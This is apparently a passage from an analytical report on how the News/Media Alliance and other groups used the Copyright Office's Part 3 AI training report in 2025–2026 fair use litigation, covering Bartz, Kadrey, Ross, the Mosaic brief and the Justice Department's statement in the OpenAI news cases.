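On 8 June 2026 the House passed H.R. 6028, a bill under which the president would appoint future Registers with the Senate's approval. Morelle spoke in favour of it. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026), he said the bill made clear that the Office would remain in the legislative branch.

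Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in a Techdirt article that the change would make the Office much more political. His concern is reasonable, because a president could then choose a Register based on the candidate's views on AI training, although the Senate could reject the choice. The bill went to the Senate after the House vote.

### The report's status since the dismissal

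Moss warned on 11 May 2025 that the Office's new leaders might withdraw the report, and he kept a copy in case it disappeared from the website. The Office has not withdrawn it, but does not seem to have published a final version as of early December 2026. Perlmutter still cited the report as "pre-publication" when she testified to a Senate subcommittee on 12 May 2026.

In *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, Perlmutter (2026) presented the report as the Office's work and did not disown any of it. She briefly restated its conclusions on fair use and licensing.

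Her summary was more neutral than the report and left out two of the points most useful to publishers, market dilution and the finding on retrieval from news sites. But her testimony covered all of the Office's work, with only a paragraph on the report, so the omissions do not show that she had changed her mind. She described the first three parts of the AI study and did not mention a fourth.

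## How the Alliance used the report in court and in policy, 2025 to 2026

Of three briefs that the Alliance filed or co-signed in AI training cases between November 2025 and August 2026, only the last cites the Part 3 report. When the report came out, Bloomberg Law's *Authors Point to Copyright Office AI Analysis to Bolster Suits* (2025) described it as a detailed counter to AI companies' main defence in dozens of lawsuits, but also called the Office's reading of market harm expansive and untested. Six weeks later, two federal judges in San Francisco considered the same kinds of market harm and disagreed about one of them.

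### The rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use and "spectacularly" transformative. He rejected market dilution as a harm under copyright law, comparing the authors' argument to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. He also held that the law did not entitle the authors to a market for licensing books as training data. He ruled against Anthropic on a separate point, its downloading of pirated books to build a permanent library.

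Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but on narrower grounds. He agreed that training was highly transformative but thought dilution could defeat a fair use defence in many cases. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works. Meta won because the thirteen authors offered no meaningful evidence that dilution would hurt sales of their books. Like Alsup, Chhabria rejected the licensing argument, which he considered circular.

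One judge had supported the Office's most novel idea, dilution, and another had opposed it. Both had rejected its more conventional argument about lost licensing fees, but a third federal judge had accepted licensing harm in February 2025, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. None of these rulings binds other courts. *Kadrey* also showed that publishers would need evidence of lost sales. The report could not provide it, because the Office had not examined the market for any particular plaintiff's work.

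In a remark especially helpful to news publishers, Chhabria said he expected a model that could give accurate information about current events to greatly harm the print news market. He did not have to decide this, because the case was about books. The remark also applies better to retrieval than to training, because a model's knowledge stops when its training ends and it can describe later events only by fetching someone's account of them. Some of the harm would also come from passing on facts, which copyright does not protect.

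### Statements outside court

Anthropic and the authors announced a preliminary settlement in August 2025. In a News/Media Alliance statement, Coffey said the settlement reflected "a growing recognition" that AI companies must compensate creators for using their works. She did not mention the Office or its report.

The settlement is weaker evidence for her point than it seems. Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training, so the main claim left for trial concerned the pirated library. A developer could take the settlement as a reason to avoid pirate sites without concluding that it needs licences to train. The Office's view that unlawful access should count against fair use was more relevant to this dispute than its findings on licensing.

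The Alliance has also campaigned abroad. On 20 October 2026 it published *Dozens of International Media Organizations Back Australian Creatives*, about a coalition letter warning against changes to Australian copyright law. Australia has no general fair use defence, so the Part 3 report's reading of the four US fair use factors can serve only as an example in that debate.

### The *Ross* brief

On 26 November 2025 the Alliance filed a brief in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, supporting Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence. Ross, a start-up, wanted to train a legal search tool on the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, but Ross used more than 2,000 headnotes anyway. The district court rejected Ross's fair use defence, and Ross appealed.

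The News/Media Alliance (2025) argued that Ross had copied the headnotes to build a substitute for the service that contained them, a purpose that weighs against fair use under *Warhol*. It distinguished the older technology cases much as it had in 2023, and added that Ross could have trained its tool on the judgments themselves.

The Alliance identified two market harms. Customers might use Ross instead of Westlaw, and other developers might stop paying to license headnotes as training data. It argued that Thomson Reuters's refusal to license Ross did not eliminate the licensing market, because a copyright owner may change its mind. As evidence that such a market existed, the Alliance counted more than 100 licences between copyright owners and AI developers. It cited press reports that Amazon would pay the New York Times at least $20 million a year, and that OpenAI's deal with News Corp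 was worth more than $250 million.

The Alliance also warned that a victory for Ross could encourage AI companies to take news for competing products, and it thought retrieval increased this danger. But Ross's tool answered questions with existing judgments and did not show users the headnotes, so a ruling for Thomson Reuters would help publishers more directly on training than on retrieval. If Ross won, publishers could still argue that a chatbot is different because it gives users the substance of what it copied.

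The Alliance did not cite the Part 3 report anywhere in the brief, although the Office had supported publishers on both retrieval and licensing markets. There are several possible explanations:

- The report is about generative AI, and the Alliance emphasised that Ross's tool was not generative in order to distinguish *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.
- The district court had already accepted the licensing argument, and an appeals court has to review that ruling, whereas it can ignore an agency's report.
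- Ross could have answered with the Office's finding that training general-purpose models will often be transformative.
- The report was still a pre-publication version, and Perlmutter was in court over her job.

Lack of space is an unlikely reason, because the brief was 4,402 words long and the federal rules allow 6,500. The brief does not show which of the other explanations, if any, is right.

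The Third Circuit does not seem to have ruled by late August 2026. The Alliance and two other associations filed a brief on closely related questions that month and cited no decision from that court.

### Two joint briefs in California

On 30 March 2026 the Alliance joined three other associations in supporting music publishers who had sued Anthropic over song lyrics. The Association of American Publishers' *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026) cites the Alliance's 2023 white paper on the value of news as training data and quotes Chhabria on competing works, but again leaves out the Office's report.

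Much of their argument was about licensing. They said the market for training data had been less developed when the parties argued *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and that ignoring a market because it was new would be "equally circular". This only partly answers Chhabria's objection that anybody can describe an unpaid use as a lost fee, which would be true of an old market too. The associations had a better answer in the *Texaco* ruling on existing and likely markets, and they supported it with a chart of 15 companies that had licensed text for AI products. One was ProRata, which had signed up more than 1,000 publishers, some of them through the Alliance's licence.

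The chart did not separate licences for training from licences for retrieval. A developer may pay for reliable access to new or paywalled stories without accepting that it needs permission to train on old ones. The associations also cited an estimate that the market for AI training datasets was worth $2.62 billion in 2024. The Alliance and its partners used a different estimate in their August brief, $7.47 billion, from a market study that covered images, video and audio as well as text. Such estimates are weak evidence of what developers pay for journalism.

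The associations called a retrieval service that copies news to produce competing summaries "plainly infringing", whereas the Office had said only that such a use was less likely to be transformative.

The Alliance finally cited the report on 27 August 2026, in a case authors had brought against the AI company Databricks and its MosaicML business. The Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) included a brief it filed jointly with the Alliance and a scientific publishers' association. The three groups quoted the Office's warning about market dilution, then a similar passage from *Kadrey*.

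The associations then offered the kind of evidence that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had lacked. They cited a 2026 working paper by the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel for the claim that the number of e-books published each month had tripled since ChatGPT's release. A study published that August by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per book had fallen most in the genres where AI text had spread furthest, a pattern they described as consistent with dilution. The pattern does not prove that AI caused the losses, because readers' tastes may also have changed in those genres.

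Both studies were about books. The only source the associations cited on online publishing was an article in The Atlantic, so the Alliance's members still lacked comparable evidence that AI output had diluted the market for news.

The associations did not mention the Office's views on transformative use. They argued that training on expressive works to generate expressive works is not transformative, which is hard to reconcile with the Office's statement that training a general-purpose model often will be. They also did not cite the Office's views on licensing, which could have helped them against both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

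The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, jointly filed an opposing brief. They argued that copyright does not protect anyone from creative competition, and that the alleged harms were speculative. New sales data may show that the harms are not speculative, but they cannot rebut the first argument, because the amount of competition from non-infringing works does not matter if such competition is not a legal harm.

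| Date | Document | Cites the Part 3 report? | Main support on market harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | News/Media Alliance, statement on the Anthropic settlement | No | None |
| 26 November 2025 | News/Media Alliance, brief in *Ross* | No | District court's ruling; more than 100 licences |
| 30 March 2026 | Association of American Publishers and others, brief in *Concord v. Anthropic* | No | *Kadrey*; chart of 15 licensees |
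| 27 August 2026 | Association of American Publishers and others, brief in *Mosaic* | Yes, on market dilution | *Kadrey*; studies of book sales; AI licences |

### The Justice Department backs OpenAI

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the combined suits of news publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan. The law professor Matthew Sag compared the statement to an amicus brief that the government can file without the court's permission. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reported that the filing was only advisory and seemed to be the government's first intervention in the lawsuits over AI training.

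The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) that training is highly transformative because a developer copies articles to build an interactive model, while a newspaper publishes them to inform readers. It also warned that licensing costs could leave the market to the largest technology companies, and that the fees would disproportionately benefit "legacy media outlets".

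Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar argument to the Office about competition, and the Office replied that this was a matter for antitrust law. A few days before the government's filing, the Alliance and its partners had argued the opposite in *Mosaic*, saying that without licensing, only large firms could afford to assemble the data. That claim is doubtful for ordinary web text, which Common Crawl provides free. But the Justice Department did not show that licensing would exclude small developers either. It took no position on whether licensing was feasible, and a fee based on use would cost a start-up much less than a fixed payment.

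The government limited its argument to training and acknowledged that other stages might raise different questions. Even if the court fully accepted that argument, publishers could still pursue their claims about retrieval. The Justice Department also pointed out that publishers could sell access to live or paywalled material whether or not training was fair use. That helps publishers' income, but it weakens their argument that existing deals prove there is a market for training rights.

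Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* contrasted the government's position with the Office's more cautious, fact-specific analysis. The New York Times, the Daily News and three other news plaintiffs used that difference in a reply on 28 September. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026), they said the government's filing deserved "no weight at all". They complained that the government had not engaged with the Office's report, including its views on copying from pirate sites. They also said it had filed before the parties submitted their evidence, and had departed from a March 2026 White House policy framework that encouraged licensing.

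The complaint about evidence is fair, but it also applies to the report, which the Office published more than a year before the parties asked for a ruling. The report has an advantage because the Office had studied the subject for almost two years and had answered comments from both sides. The argument about the White House framework is weaker because, according to the Justice Department, the framework invited Congress to consider collective licensing but also stated that training on copyrighted material does not break copyright law.

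The reply came from the plaintiffs, and the Alliance is not a party to the litigation, so the reply does not show that the Alliance relied on the report.

### The October 2026 briefs

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the news cases without a trial (*Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities*). The publishers opposed the request, arguing that the technology companies wanted to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

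The Alliance filed its own brief for the publishers on 30 October. Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits against OpenAI* listed ProPublica, the National Newspaper Association and the National Press Photographers Association as co-signers. It is unclear whether the brief cited the Part 3 report. The signers had more reason to cite it than in the earlier cases, because these lawsuits are about news and cover both training and retrieval.

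The case attracted an unusual number of outside briefs. Harfield (2026), in *Majority of 'In Re*, counted 52 and reported that most supported the copyright owners. She was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which had filed one of the briefs. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, recommended the briefs as a guide to the main disagreements over AI and copyright.

Public Knowledge and the American Library Association had both objected to Perlmutter's dismissal, but they supported OpenAI and Microsoft. Their objection evidently did not depend on agreeing with publishers about AI.

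Sag also filed a brief. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) listed it as supporting neither side, but Sag had written that he broadly agreed with most of the Justice Department's argument. He thought much of the argument followed the principle of non-expressive use, which he had defended for more than a decade.

If that principle applies to training, the developer has taken nothing the publisher owns. That would undermine both of the publishers' main claims of market harm, because competition from new articles would be ordinary competition and the publisher would have no right to the fee it says it lost. The Office had rejected this view of training. The principle also helps a developer much less if its chatbot reproduces an article or closely paraphrases one it has just retrieved.

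Stein approved the filing of 56 outside briefs on 6 November 2026. He had not ruled on fair use by 11 November, when Hendrix reported that Stein would soon take up the question.
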